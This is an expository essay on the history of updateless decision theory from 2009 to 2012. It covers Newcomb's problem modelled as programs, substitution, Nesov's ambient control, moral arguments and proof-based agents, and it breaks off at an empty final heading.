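# From substituting the agent's code to ambient control and proof-based updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2012

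## The setting: a deterministic agent inside a program it can read

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard method calculates each option's expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and recommends the option with the highest. This method assumes that the agent has several options and that each would have some outcome. Updateless decision theory is a family of proposals developed from 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and on a related private mailing list. In these proposals, the agent is a computer program with access to its own source code. This casts doubt on the standard assumption, because a deterministic program does what its code makes it do, and it is unclear what its "other options" would be.

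### Newcomb's problem as a program

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. A very reliable predictor (on LessWrong usually a being called Omega) sets out two boxes. One holds 1,000 dollars. The other holds 1,000,000 dollars if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The player chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes. Taking both seems to add 1,000 dollars whatever the second box holds, but players who take both go home with 1,000 dollars, while those who take only the second go home with 1,000,000.

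Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote the puzzle as two functions. The agent program, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action: 1 for taking only the second box, 2 for taking both. The world program, world(), has no inputs. It computes the utility of what happens, and it calls agent() twice on the way:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
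    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. If agent() returns 1, the second box holds a million and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the second box is empty and world() returns 1,000. In the informal story, it seems a player could also get 1,001,000 by taking both boxes after the predictor expected one, or zero by taking one box after the predictor expected both. The program rules out these results because both calls run the same deterministic code and must return the same answer. This weakens the argument for taking both boxes, which compares the two actions while holding the contents of the second box fixed. Each of its comparisons is between a payoff that world() can return and one that it cannot.

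Slepnev also let agent() read the source code of both programs, so nothing is random or hidden. The task is to write an agent() that makes world() return as high a value as possible, for many different worlds and without knowing beforehand which one it will face. The agent has to reason about the code of world() rather than run it, because world() would call agent(), agent() would run world() again, and neither would ever finish.

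Suppose agent() returns 1, but before doing so it considers what it would get by returning 2. The statement "agent() returns 2" is false in the same way as "7 is even". A person wondering about a job they turned down can imagine a slightly different past in which they took it. But agent() has no input or coin toss to vary, and a program that returned 2 would be a different program. So one of the two suppositions the agent needs to compare contradicts its own code, which it can read.

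world() raises the same difficulty. An engineer's control problem normally states the outcome as a function of some variable that the controller sets. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, pointed out that world() has no such variable. It is a constant program, one without parameters, and its code alone fixes its output. What could it mean for the agent to control a number that is already settled?

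A programmer outside the program can write two versions of agent(), run world() with each, and observe that one earns 1,000,000 and the other 1,000. In the discussion below Slepnev's post, this comparison was the test of whether an agent does well. But the agent is only one of those versions and has to work out the ranking from inside the program. A reader in the same discussion remarked that the standard method of tabulating the utility of each possible action doesn't help here, because it already assumes some notion of what the agent "could" do.

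### Choosing without updating

"Updateless" refers to a separate departure from the standard method. Most decision theories have the agent revise its beliefs based on what it observes and then pick the best act given those beliefs. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a game in which this method does badly. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for 100 dollars. On heads, it pays the player 10,000 dollars, provided it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. The player has to decide whether to pay after the coin has landed tails.

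A player who updates on the toss ignores the heads case, sees only a loss of 100 dollars and refuses. Averaged over both sides of the coin, however, being someone who pays is worth −100 × 0.5 + 10,000 × 0.5 = 4,950 dollars, while being someone who refuses is worth nothing. A player who knew of the game in advance could commit to paying by signing a contract with a penalty for refusing, but Nesov prevented this by having the player learn of the game only after the toss. An updateless agent still pays, because it values a response across all the worlds it cares about, including those its observations have ruled out.

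The agent still uses its observations, as inputs on which its response can depend, even though it never updates its probabilities on them. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the post that founded the approach, illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. The agent sees the balls drawn one at a time, states the probability of red before each draw, and earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. Without revising a probability distribution over the possible orders of the balls, it looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all the orders. That function returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities. The two approaches give different answers in cases like the coin game, where what the agent does in one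 world changes what it receives in another.

Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory had a flaw, which he reported in February 2010. When it received an input, it looked for the best output for that input alone. In one example, Omega copies the player, tells one copy "you are number 1" and the other "you are number 2", and offers each a choice between A and B. Each copy gets 10 dollars if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. When copy 1 considers answering A to the input "1", the payoff also depends on the answer to the input "2", which that supposition leaves open. The same is true of B, so the two answers look equally good. If both copies break the tie in the same way, say alphabetically, both answer A and get nothing.

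The corrected version, UDT1.1, chooses a policy, meaning a complete mapping from possible observations to actions. There are four policies in the copying game:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 dollars |
| A | B | 10 dollars |
| B | A | 10 dollars |
| B | B | 0 dollars |

Each copy ranks the four policies before it takes its own number into account. Two policies tie for first place, and a fixed rule such as alphabetical order selects the one that answers A to "1" and B to "2". Because the copies run the same code, they select the same policy. Each copy then applies that policy to its own number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

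Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, stated the rule formally. The agent picks the policy f with the greatest

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible joint histories E of all the world programs, U(E) is the value of such a history, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs will run that way if the agent implements f. In the original version M took an input and a single output where the corrected one takes a policy. M stands for what Wei Dai called mathematical intuition, a module that somehow assigns probabilities to the logical consequences of an output, and he left it unspecified. One could rescue the original version in the copying game by supposing that M happens to expect the other copy to answer differently. That would be putting the solution in by hand, since M has to be a general procedure and nobody may adjust it to suit one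 game.

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, agent() receives no observations, so a policy is just an act. The correction therefore changes nothing, and the problem with asking "what if I returned 2?" remains.

### Implication, proof and Löb's theorem

Most of the later work phrases that question as an implication. In formal logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. If agent() returns 1, then it is true that agent()==2 implies world()==1000, and also that agent()==2 implies world()==5 or any other number. The agent therefore learns nothing about the value of returning 2 from the fact that such an implication is true.

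A contradiction is even worse, because every statement follows from it. Suppose both P and not-P hold. From P we can infer "P or Q", and since not-P rules out P, Q must hold. An agent that proved agent()==1 and then assumed agent()==2 could therefore derive any claim about its payoff.

For this reason, the proof-based theories use the implications that the agent can prove. The usual system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, which has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication and a principle of induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements such as "agent() returns 1" and "S has a proof in PA". Any computation that finishes also has a PA proof that traces it step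 by step. If agent() returns 1, PA therefore proves that it does, and also proves all the empty implications about it returning 2. The theories depend on the agent not finding that proof before it has to answer.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0=1, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, if PA is consistent, then PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound and use that assumption when they reason about the agent, but an agent confined to PA cannot use it.

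Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 why PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. He constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in PA". If PA proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent PA therefore does not prove G. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "if PA is consistent, then G has no proof in PA". The second half of that sentence amounts to G, so if PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do.

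Martin Löb generalised Gödel's result in 1955. Löb's theorem is that, for any sentence S, if PA proves "if S is provable, then S", then PA proves S. PA can therefore prove that a proof of S would be trustworthy only if it also proves S itself. When S is 0=1, "if S is provable, then S" is another way of writing that PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency only if it also proves 0=1, which is Gödel's result. The theorem also applies to a sentence H that amounts to "H is provable in PA". PA immediately proves "if H is provable, then H", so by Löb's theorem it proves H, even though nothing supports H except its own provability. A program that acts on what it proves can give rise to sentences of a similar form.

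### The people and the dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong in February 2009, had his own theory, timeless decision theory, but had described it only in fragments. Wei Dai wrote his August post partly because he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish soon. Yudkowsky answered within a week with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Under his theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of the abstract computation it carries out. Gary Drescher, who had written on related puzzles in his book *Good and Real* (2006), contributed his own proposal and later a troublesome test case. Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, and Nesov did the most to formalize Wei Dai's sketch in logic. Benja Fallenstein took part in the later discussion of misleading proofs, and in 2014 wrote the opening post of a research forum on the same subjects.

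Most of the earlier dates below appear in *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2009 | Wei Dai posts the first version of updateless decision theory |
| 19 August 2009 | Yudkowsky posts his summary of timeless decision theory |
| 20 August 2009 | Drescher proposes "metacircular" decision theory in a comment |
| February 2010 | Wei Dai moves from acts to policies (UDT1.1) |
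| April 2010 | Drescher sends the private list a problem in which the agent can simulate its predictor |
| 12 August 2010 | Slepnev posts the proof-searching agent |
| 5 September 2010 | Nesov posts his account of ambient control |
| May 2011 | Slepnev makes Drescher's problem public |
| December 2011 | A version appears whose agent can consult an oracle on whether programs halt |
| March 2012 | Posts follow on predictable decisions, on search without a limit on proof length, and on proofs that make themselves true |
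| May 2012 | A post on "consequentialist formal systems" carries Nesov's line further |

Slepnev credited his formalisation to Nesov's notion of ambient control, and credited that notion in turn to Wei Dai's theory. Nesov's own post came out about three weeks after Slepnev's. Slepnev could credit the idea before Nesov posted about it because of the private list, where Slepnev's text had begun as an email.

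These exchanges produced three answers to the agent's question. On the substitution view, the agent replaces the calls to agent() in world() with each possible action in turn, runs the altered program, and picks the action with the best result. On the ambient view, the agent leaves world() unchanged and infers from the definitions of the two programs what its decision implies about the outcome. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *ambient decision theory* describes this view as updateless decision theory with first-order logic in place of mathematical intuition. On the proof-search view, the agent searches formal proofs up to some length for theorems of the form "this action implies that utility" and takes the action with the highest utility found.

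## Substitution: replace the agent's calls with each possible answer

In substitution, the agent edits the source code of the world program, world(), replacing every call to agent() with the same action. It runs the edited program once for each possible action and returns the action with the highest result.

Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem has two call sites. With 1 in both places, the program becomes:

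```
def world_with_1():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if 1 == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if 1 == 2 else 0)
```

This program returns 1,000,000. With 2 in both places it returns 1,000, so agent() returns 1 and gets the million.

The agent runs an altered program that no longer calls agent(), so the program's output doesn't depend on what agent() returns. The agent therefore never has to assume that agent() returns 2 when it in fact returns 1. This also avoids the endless loop in which agent() runs world() and world() runs agent().

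### What does a search for proofs add?

Slepnev's own agent searches for proofs instead, and readers of *What a reduction of "could" could look like* asked in August 2010 whether it needed to. One of them brought up the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Every route has a length, whatever method produced it, so a programmer can judge a quick approximate method by how close its routes come to the shortest. The reader had hoped for a similar standard in decision theory, but in Slepnev's approach "what would happen if I did X" seemed to depend on the agent's own search for proofs.

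Slepnev answered that most of these proofs only require finding the calls to agent() in world(), not analyzing how agent() works. The reader then asked what the search adds over putting each constant into every call site and keeping the one with the best result. "Admittedly, not much," Slepnev replied. His agent would also notice a routine with another name that provably returned the same value as agent(). But he had written the post to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider actions it won't take.

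Another reader proposed a simple method. The agent would replace itself in world() with a program that always outputs 1, then with one that always outputs 2, and so on, compute the payoff each time, and output the number that gave the highest payoff. The reader challenged Slepnev to name something world() could do that would make this method perform worse than his.

Where the call sites are visible, substitution needs only one run of an ordinary program per action, while the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. A programmer can implement substitution without formal logic. It also gives every action exactly one number, as long as the rest of the world program halts. A search for proofs may find nothing, and when a reader pointed this out, Slepnev suggested that the agent could then act at random or return zero.

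Substitution takes more computation when the agent chooses a policy. The agent then fills each call site from a table that lists an action for every observation. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2^10 = 1,024 tables to try, which is still a routine calculation.

### When substitution gives the right answer

Let W(a) be the output of the world program when every call to agent() is replaced with the action a. Suppose that world() uses agent() only for its return value. If agent() returns a, then W(a) equals world(), because replacing a call with the value it returns doesn't change what a program computes. Substitution therefore gives the right output for the action the agent takes, and can be wrong only about the other actions.

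For those, the standard is again the programmer's comparison from outside, so W(b) should equal what world() returns with an agent that returns b. This holds for every b if world() depends on the agent only through its return value, and if that value affects the outcome only through the replaced calls.

Slepnev accepted the restriction to return values when his second reader pressed him on it. A world program that inspects the agent's source code, or counts its computing steps, can pay two agents differently even though they return the same number. One LessWrong reader gave the example of a world that pays a dollar only if the agent's source code is a prime number. As Slepnev noted, such a world can single out any given agent and penalise it, so no agent can do well in all of them, whether or not it uses substitution.

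The requirement about replaced calls causes more trouble. A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* again defended plain substitution, and the reply was a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is a separately written program, agent2(), that returns the same value as agent(). Substitution replaces the call to agent() but leaves agent2() unchanged.

In *How do you know that a given syntactic specification of a function*, a discussion from May 2011, one participant proposed to forbid such cases by requiring the world program to receive the agent's choice as an argument and to contain no other reference to it. The participant had found that this makes underspecified problems easier to notice. The other side asked for a formal statement of the rule. They also asked how anyone could make sure that the world program had no hidden dependence on the agent, since someone could copy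 the agent's code, rename all the symbols, scramble it, and run it inside several layers of emulators somewhere in the world program.

That objection seems right to me as computer science, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs return the same value.

If the hidden copy also uses substitution, the endless loop comes back too, because the altered world program still calls the copy, and the copy runs the altered world program again.

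### Wei Dai's computational and logical consequences

Wei Dai had already drawn this boundary in August 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes what follows if the agent program returns Y instead of Z on a certain input. Any program that calls the agent with that input will receive Y, so someone who knows the calling program can trace the difference through the rest of its run. Wei Dai named these effects the computational consequences of Y, and substitution calculates them.

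Wei Dai then described a wider class, the logical consequences. If a program never calls the agent but calls another routine that always gives the same output as the agent for the same input, the agent's choice must affect that program too. The link can also be looser, as when the other routine returns only the first bit of the agent's output, or agrees with the agent on some inputs but not others. An agent generally can't be certain of such links, because it doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. Wei Dai called reasoning under such uncertainty an open problem and left it to the mathematical intuition module for now.

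Substitution was therefore only ever half of the proposal. The post does invite the narrower reading, since at one point Wei Dai has the AI look into a program, find all the instances where that program calls it, and choose the output with the best results. His first example, however, already needs the other half. It is the counterfactual mugging with the sides of the coin swapped, so that Omega asks for the money on heads:

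```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if agent("heads") == "pay":
            balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if Omega_Predict(agent, "heads") == "pay":
            balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The agent wants the highest average balance over the two sides of the coin. If the prediction follows the choice, paying leaves 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails, an average of 5,050. Refusing leaves 100 either way. But the program contains only one visible call to the agent, in the heads branch. On tails, the agent's code goes into Omega_Predict, whose contents Wei Dai didn't show. An agent that replaces only the visible call holds the prediction fixed, and gets these averages:

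| Prediction held fixed | Agent pays | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| "pay" | 5,050 | 5,100 |
| "refuse" | 50 | 100 |

Paying costs 50 on average in both rows, so this agent refuses. An accurate Omega predicts the refusal, and the agent ends up with 100. The agent's figure for refusing was correct, and nothing that happens afterwards reveals the mistake in its figure for paying.

The mathematical intuition module is supposed to connect the agent's choice to the prediction. Let p be the probability that the prediction is "pay" if the agent pays, and q the probability of the same prediction if it refuses. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing 100 + 5,000q, so the agent should pay whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.01. Even a poor predictor would be accurate enough to make paying the better choice, but the calculation takes p and q as given.

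Nesov himself at first thought that updateless decision theory worked by substitution. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) is an introduction that reduces the theory to choosing the strategy with the best expected utility before any updating. In the comments, Nesov wrote that the theory doesn't search the environment for copies of the agent and requires a problem statement that lists the agent's locations. AlephNeil asked whether the agent would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where Omega examines a program with the agent's source code but a different name. Nesov thought that whoever wrote the problem had to settle this by hand before the agent saw it.

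Wei Dai corrected Nesov, explaining that S in his examples stood for the agent's actual source code, which the agent knows. He had never meant to give the agent a list of its locations. The agent was supposed to deal with copies and predictions of itself implicitly, though Dai admitted that this had problems he couldn't yet solve. Nesov agreed that he had mistaken the toy examples for the whole theory, and wrote that the mathematical intuition module would search for the points where the agent controls the world.

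### Replacing the agent in a physical world

One can also replace the agent in a physical world. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Fallenstein described a model of decisions that he had once believed in. A function step() takes the complete state of the world and returns its state an instant later. For each possible decision X, one takes the state at the moment when the agent has just decided and swaps the agent for a version that has decided on X, leaving everything else unchanged. Applying step() repeatedly then gives a definite future for every X, and a utility function can rank those futures. Real decision-making would approximate this calculation, which no one could carry out in full.

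Fallenstein gave up the idea because of a case in which Omega makes two identical physical copies of a person and has them play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In this game each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With one common set of payoffs, the agent's results are:

| Agent's action | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
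|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

The physical method replaces one body and leaves the other alone, so the copy does the same thing in every future that the agent compares. Defecting raises the agent's payoff from 5 to 6 if the copy cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the copy defects, so the agent defects. But the copy reasons the same way and defects too, and each gets 1. Exact copies in identical situations can only both get 5 or both get 1, so an agent using a method that replaced both bodies would compare those two results and cooperate.

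Fallenstein concluded that decision theory requires asking what would happen if a given computation returned something else, though he added that it isn't obvious what this means. Another participant, torekp, defended the physical version, arguing that everyday talk of what a person could do concerns physical possibilities. Physical laws support such claims without paradox, as when we use the gas laws to work out what the pressure would be at twice the temperature. A person who can't read their own source code can also think "if I did A" without contradiction. torekp thought suppositions about computations should supplement the physical ones, not replace them. That is reasonable for most human decisions, where nobody has an exact copy. It doesn't help with the copying case, where the two kinds of supposition lead to different actions and the agent has to pick one.

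### Replacing a node in a causal graph

Yudkowsky's 2009 theory repairs the physical method by changing what the agent replaces. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. To work out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, one cuts the arrows into its node, sets the node to that value, and recomputes everything downstream. This is substitution in another notation, with cutting the arrows corresponding to deleting the call and recomputing corresponding to running the altered program.

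Causal decision theory, the standard theory that recommends taking both boxes, performs this operation on the physical act. The prediction came earlier and isn't caused by the act, so its probability stays the same, and taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. Yudkowsky argued in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that the causal graph lacks a node. Suppose two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows each machine's exact starting conditions but hasn't worked out the product. The usual rules for causal graphs imply that, given this knowledge, the two displays should be independent. But an observer who learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088 will expect the same number on Venus. Yudkowsky inferred that the displays share a cause missing from the graph, which is the result of the abstract computation.

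A choosing agent is also running a computation. In Yudkowsky's graph for Newcomb's problem, a node for the output of that computation has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction. Setting the node to "one box" changes both and yields a million. In the copying case, the node has an arrow to each copy. The agent picks the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe),

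where the sum runs over the outcomes O and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". The formula mentions the very computation that evaluates it. Yudkowsky pointed out that it doesn't have to run itself to find A, because it assumes a value for its own output, much as substitution writes a constant where the call used to be.

Yudkowsky explained in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that the theory's agent draws no new conclusions about the causes of its output, but recomputes all the effects, including those it has already observed. This matters in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where a traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who predicts people well will take the traveller to the city only if the traveller will pay on arrival. In AlephNeil's numbers, rescue is worth 10, payment costs 1, and staying in the desert is worth 0. The rescue depends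 on the output of the traveller's computation, so when the traveller, already in the city, recomputes the effects of refusing to pay, the rescue never takes place. The traveller therefore compares 9 for paying with 0 for refusing, instead of the 10 that refusing would yield if the rescue were held fixed.

Yudkowsky claimed success for problems in which the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes, not the exact algorithm behind it. This resembles the requirement that world() use only the return value. A reader commenting on his post soon found a case that doesn't fit. Omega's AIs, which all run timeless decision theory, play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. The human player submits one more AI, whose source code Omega's AIs know. If it runs causal decision theory, it will defect. Each of Omega's AIs considers itself equally likely to face the submitted AI or another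 timeless AI. They expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate and the submitted AI gets 6. Had the player submitted another timeless AI, everyone would have cooperated and it would have got 5. Yudkowsky found the dilemma interesting but replied that it falls outside the class of problems he meant, because the opponents respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs.

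Constructing the graph is harder. Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009) compared several nodes at which the agent could intervene. One alternative to the computation is the agent's "innards", the internal make-up that Omega scans before filling the boxes. Intervening there also leads the agent to take one box. Pearl's rules specify what happens after an intervention, but not where to intervene. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no complete method for building graphs that contain the uncertain results of computations, especially where one computation is imperfectly correlated with another or reasons about it without simulating it exactly. His later paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, presents the approach as an extension of causal networks to correlated computations, and derives cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. That result requires a graph that already connects both players to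 a common computation. If their programs are written differently but return the same answer, someone has to discover this before connecting them in the graph.

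## Ambient control: infer where the decision matters instead of reading it off the code

Nesov wanted the agent to discover such connections for itself. *Controlling Constant Programs*, which he posted in September 2010, describes a decision problem by giving definitions of the agent program and the world program, without marking where the agent's decision makes a difference. The agent has to infer this from the two definitions. Nesov called this ambient control, because the agent controls the world program from no particular location and potentially from anywhere. He called the theory that studies it ambient decision theory.

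He began with the calls to agent() in Slepnev's world(), which look like a variable the agent can set. A programmer can replace each call with the full code of agent(), and world() will still compute the same number. After that, no single element of world() stands for the agent's choice, and an agent that searched for its own name would find nothing. Searching for its own code instead doesn't help if the predictor's code is different from the agent's.

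### A predictor with different code

The program world2() is the version of Newcomb's problem that defeats substitution:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here agent2() is the predictor. It returns the same answer as agent(), but its code need not resemble the agent's in any other way. An agent that uses substitution puts each action in place of agent() in the last line and leaves agent2() alone. It then compares these payoffs:

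| Answer of agent2(), held fixed | agent() replaced with 1 | agent() replaced with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes looks 1,000 better in each row, so the agent returns 2. The predictor also returns 2, so the second box is empty and the agent receives 1,000 instead of 1,000,000.

The top row is never available to this agent. If agent2() were a one-line program that returns 1, the agent would compare 1,000,000 with 1,001,000 and return 2, so agent2() would predict it wrongly. If agent2() returns 2, the agent compares 0 with 1,000 and again returns 2, as predicted. Every accurate predictor of a substituting agent therefore returns 2 in this problem, whatever its code.

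An agent that knows agent2() and agent() return the same answer can infer that its own action determines both. Its choice is then between 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, as in Slepnev's world(), so it returns 1 and gets the million. Its only advantage is knowing that the two programs agree, which Nesov stipulated for the example.

Nesov pointed out in the comments that the visible call in the last line isn't necessary either. The world program could call two differently written programs equivalent to the agent, one for the prediction and one for the choice, while the agent knows its own code in a third form. The world program then doesn't contain the code the agent knows as its own, so an agent that works by substitution has nothing to replace. An agent that can prove all three programs equivalent still makes the same choice as before.

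### When the problem statement displays the wrong dependence

In a third version, the problem statement tells the agent how the world program uses its action:

```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

The world passes the agent's answer to world3() as a parameter. Comparing world3(1) with world3(2) and taking the action with the larger value seems natural, but it can mislead the agent. Suppose the agent in fact takes one box, so agent2() returns 1. Then world3(1) is 1,000,000 and world3(2) is 1,001,000. Both are correct values of the function, but no agent that takes both boxes receives 1,001,000, because its predictor would have returned 2.

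Nesov called this mistake explicit dependence bias. The outcome depends on the action both through the parameter and through agent2(), and both matter equally to the right answer. The problem statement shows only the parameter, so a reader is tempted to treat it as the whole dependence. Nesov concluded that showing a dependence explicitly can make a problem harder to solve correctly, even when that dependence is part of the official statement.

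His remedy is to plug in all the parameters and then forget where they were. For world3(), this means writing a program without inputs whose only line is `return world3(agent())`. Replacing the call to world3() with its code gives a program equivalent to world2(). The agent then has to infer every dependence from the definitions, including the one the author had written as a parameter.

### How an agent can control a fixed number

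The agent can be said to control world2() even though the code of a program without inputs settles its output. In a simpler case from the LessWrong discussions, a world program calls agent() and returns 1 if the answer is odd and 0 if it is even. Its output is a constant, but an agent that reads the code can prove that an odd answer implies an output of 1, which gives it a reason to return an odd number.

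In Nesov's explanation, the definitions of the two programs determine the output, but the agent has derived only some of their consequences, and those may not include the output. The agent can't control most of the facts it hasn't derived. For example, it can try to find out whether some large number is prime, but it can't choose the answer. It usually can't infer whether agent()==1 is true before it decides, but it can make that statement true by returning 1. Every statement that follows from agent()==1 and the definitions then becomes true as well, including, in Newcomb's problem, a statement about the output of world2().

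No value changes during this process, because the world program has reflected the agent's actual decision all along. The agent doesn't know beforehand which decision that is.

One LessWrong reader doubted that this should be called control. The reader wrote that whether the number of their open eyes is odd or even depends on them, but they wouldn't normally say that they control an abstract quantity. They would say that they control a lamp that lights up depending on whether the number is odd or even. The reply was that decision theory needs a notion of control only to present the consequences of possible decisions for the agent to evaluate, so if an agent can care about abstract objects, the notion must cover them. This justifies the technical use of the word but doesn't refute the reader's point about ordinary speech.

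Another discussion applied the idea to an extreme case, a short program that runs every possible program on every input and records each step. The program has no inputs, and its code doesn't refer to anyone. But if a mathematician's choice of breakfast is the result of a computation, the record includes that computation, so on Nesov's view the mathematician controls part of the record. A sceptic answered that this depends on what the mathematician is. If the mathematician is the abstract computation, they inhabit the record as much as they inhabit the physical world. If they are a particular physical object, it is misleading to say that they control the record, because the abstract computation controls both the object and the record.

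The defender of ambient control accepted the first of these readings and argued that ordinary causal control is the special case of ambient control in which the dependence is easy to find. A description of the mathematician's own world includes the mathematician as one of its parts, whereas finding them in the record takes a great deal of inference.

### Moral arguments

An agent that reasons in this way needs some rule for turning what it proves into an action. Nesov's term for a proved statement that gives the agent a reason to act is a moral argument. For world2(), with an agent known to return either 1 or 2, one such statement is

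[agent()==1 implies world2()==1000000] and [agent()==2 implies world2()==1000].

This is a moral argument for returning 1, though "moral" has nothing to do with ethics here. Nisan, a commenter, suggested that the agent must have an axiom that lets it deduce agent()==1 from this conjunction. Nesov replied that no axiom is necessary. The definition of agent() includes an instruction to perform the action that the argument supports.

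The agent takes only one of the actions, so one of the two implications is vacuously true. The other has a true premise, so its conclusion is also true. By making that premise true, the agent determines what world2() returns.

But before it acts, the agent can't tell which implication is empty. If it proved both that returning 2 leads to 1,000 and that returning 2 leads to 2,000, it could derive a contradiction from agent()==2 and conclude that it won't return 2. Nesov held that this normally can't happen, so each action appears to have one coherent set of consequences, even though only one action is logically possible. This appearance depends on the agent not learning its own decision too early.

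Nesov inferred that a problem statement doesn't need to describe the outcomes or values of situations that never arise. The definition of world2() specifies one number, the utility of what actually happens. The agent derives the figure of 1,000 for taking both boxes through proofs about that definition. Standard decision theory starts with a list of possible outcomes and their values, whereas Nesov's agent derives such a list from a description of the actual world.

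These programs also leave out observations. Nesov suggested that the agent's decision could itself be a program with parameters, which would later respond to the agent's observations. The agent would choose this whole program without regard to what it has observed, much as the corrected version of Wei Dai's theory chooses a policy.

### Preference as a definition

In October 2010 Nesov restated the idea more generally. The agent reasons in a formal theory, such as PA or the standard axioms of set theory. Nesov extended the theory with constants for the actual action and the actual outcome, and with axioms that define them. When the definitions come from agent() and world(), the axioms are transcriptions of those programs. A moral argument then takes the form "action = 1 implies outcome = 1,000,000" and can be written without referring to any code.

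Once the programs have become axioms, the outcome no longer has to be the output of a program. Any set of axioms can define the outcome, which can be a real number or an infinite set. The agent only proves things about the definition and never needs to run it. The agent itself must still be a program that eventually acts, but it can reason about its action using any correct definition of that action.

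The agent also needs a list of formulas that it can carry out directly, such as "1" and "2". The constant for the actual action isn't on the list. It equals one of the listed formulas, but the agent doesn't know which, so an instruction to "perform the actual action" would be useless to it. Leaving the constant off the list also excludes trivial moral arguments, such as "if the agent does what it does, the outcome will be what it is".

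Since the agent uses outcomes only to rank its options, Nesov replaced the outcome with a utility and called the definition of that utility the agent's preference. The change had come up a month earlier, when the commenter Perplexed suggested renaming agent() to choice(), because the agent's beliefs and wishes all seemed to be in world(). Nesov answered that world() is part of the agent, and that preference would replace world() in his next post.

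Another exchange concerned whether preference is the definition or the thing it defines. A reader objected that many programs compute the same result, and that an agent with limited resources might prove things about one of them that it couldn't prove about another. The reader suggested identifying preference with what the programs have in common. Nesov insisted on the definition. The program world2() returns 1,000,000 when it contains an agent that takes one box. A program whose only line is `return 1000000` returns the same number, but an agent that faces it has nothing to decide. The two programs differ only in how they define the number, and ambient control operates through that difference. The reader granted that logical theories are a less arbitrary choice than programs, but noted that there are still many deductive systems to choose from, and Nesov left that choice open.

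The October version also makes precise what it means to recover a dependence. Nesov defined a utility function as a function F for which the agent can prove both that F(action) equals the actual utility and that F(X) equals some definite value for each possible action X. For world2(), the function with F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000 qualifies.

The displayed function world3() gives a misleading dependence, which the agent can't treat as a utility function as long as it doesn't know its decision. The agent can prove that world3(action) equals the actual utility, because the problem uses the function that way. But world3(1) is 1,000,000 if agent2() returns 1, and 0 if it returns 2. To prove a definite value for world3(1), the agent would have to know what agent2() returns, which is the same as its own answer.

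Nesov also argued that the agent can find only one utility function on its list of actions, unless it can prove that it will not take one of them. If two functions F and G both qualified and gave different values for some action X, the agent could prove that X leads to two different utilities, and therefore that it will not take X. On this view, most of the agent's work is finding the function, and choosing the action with the highest value is easy.

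### Was substitution abandoned?

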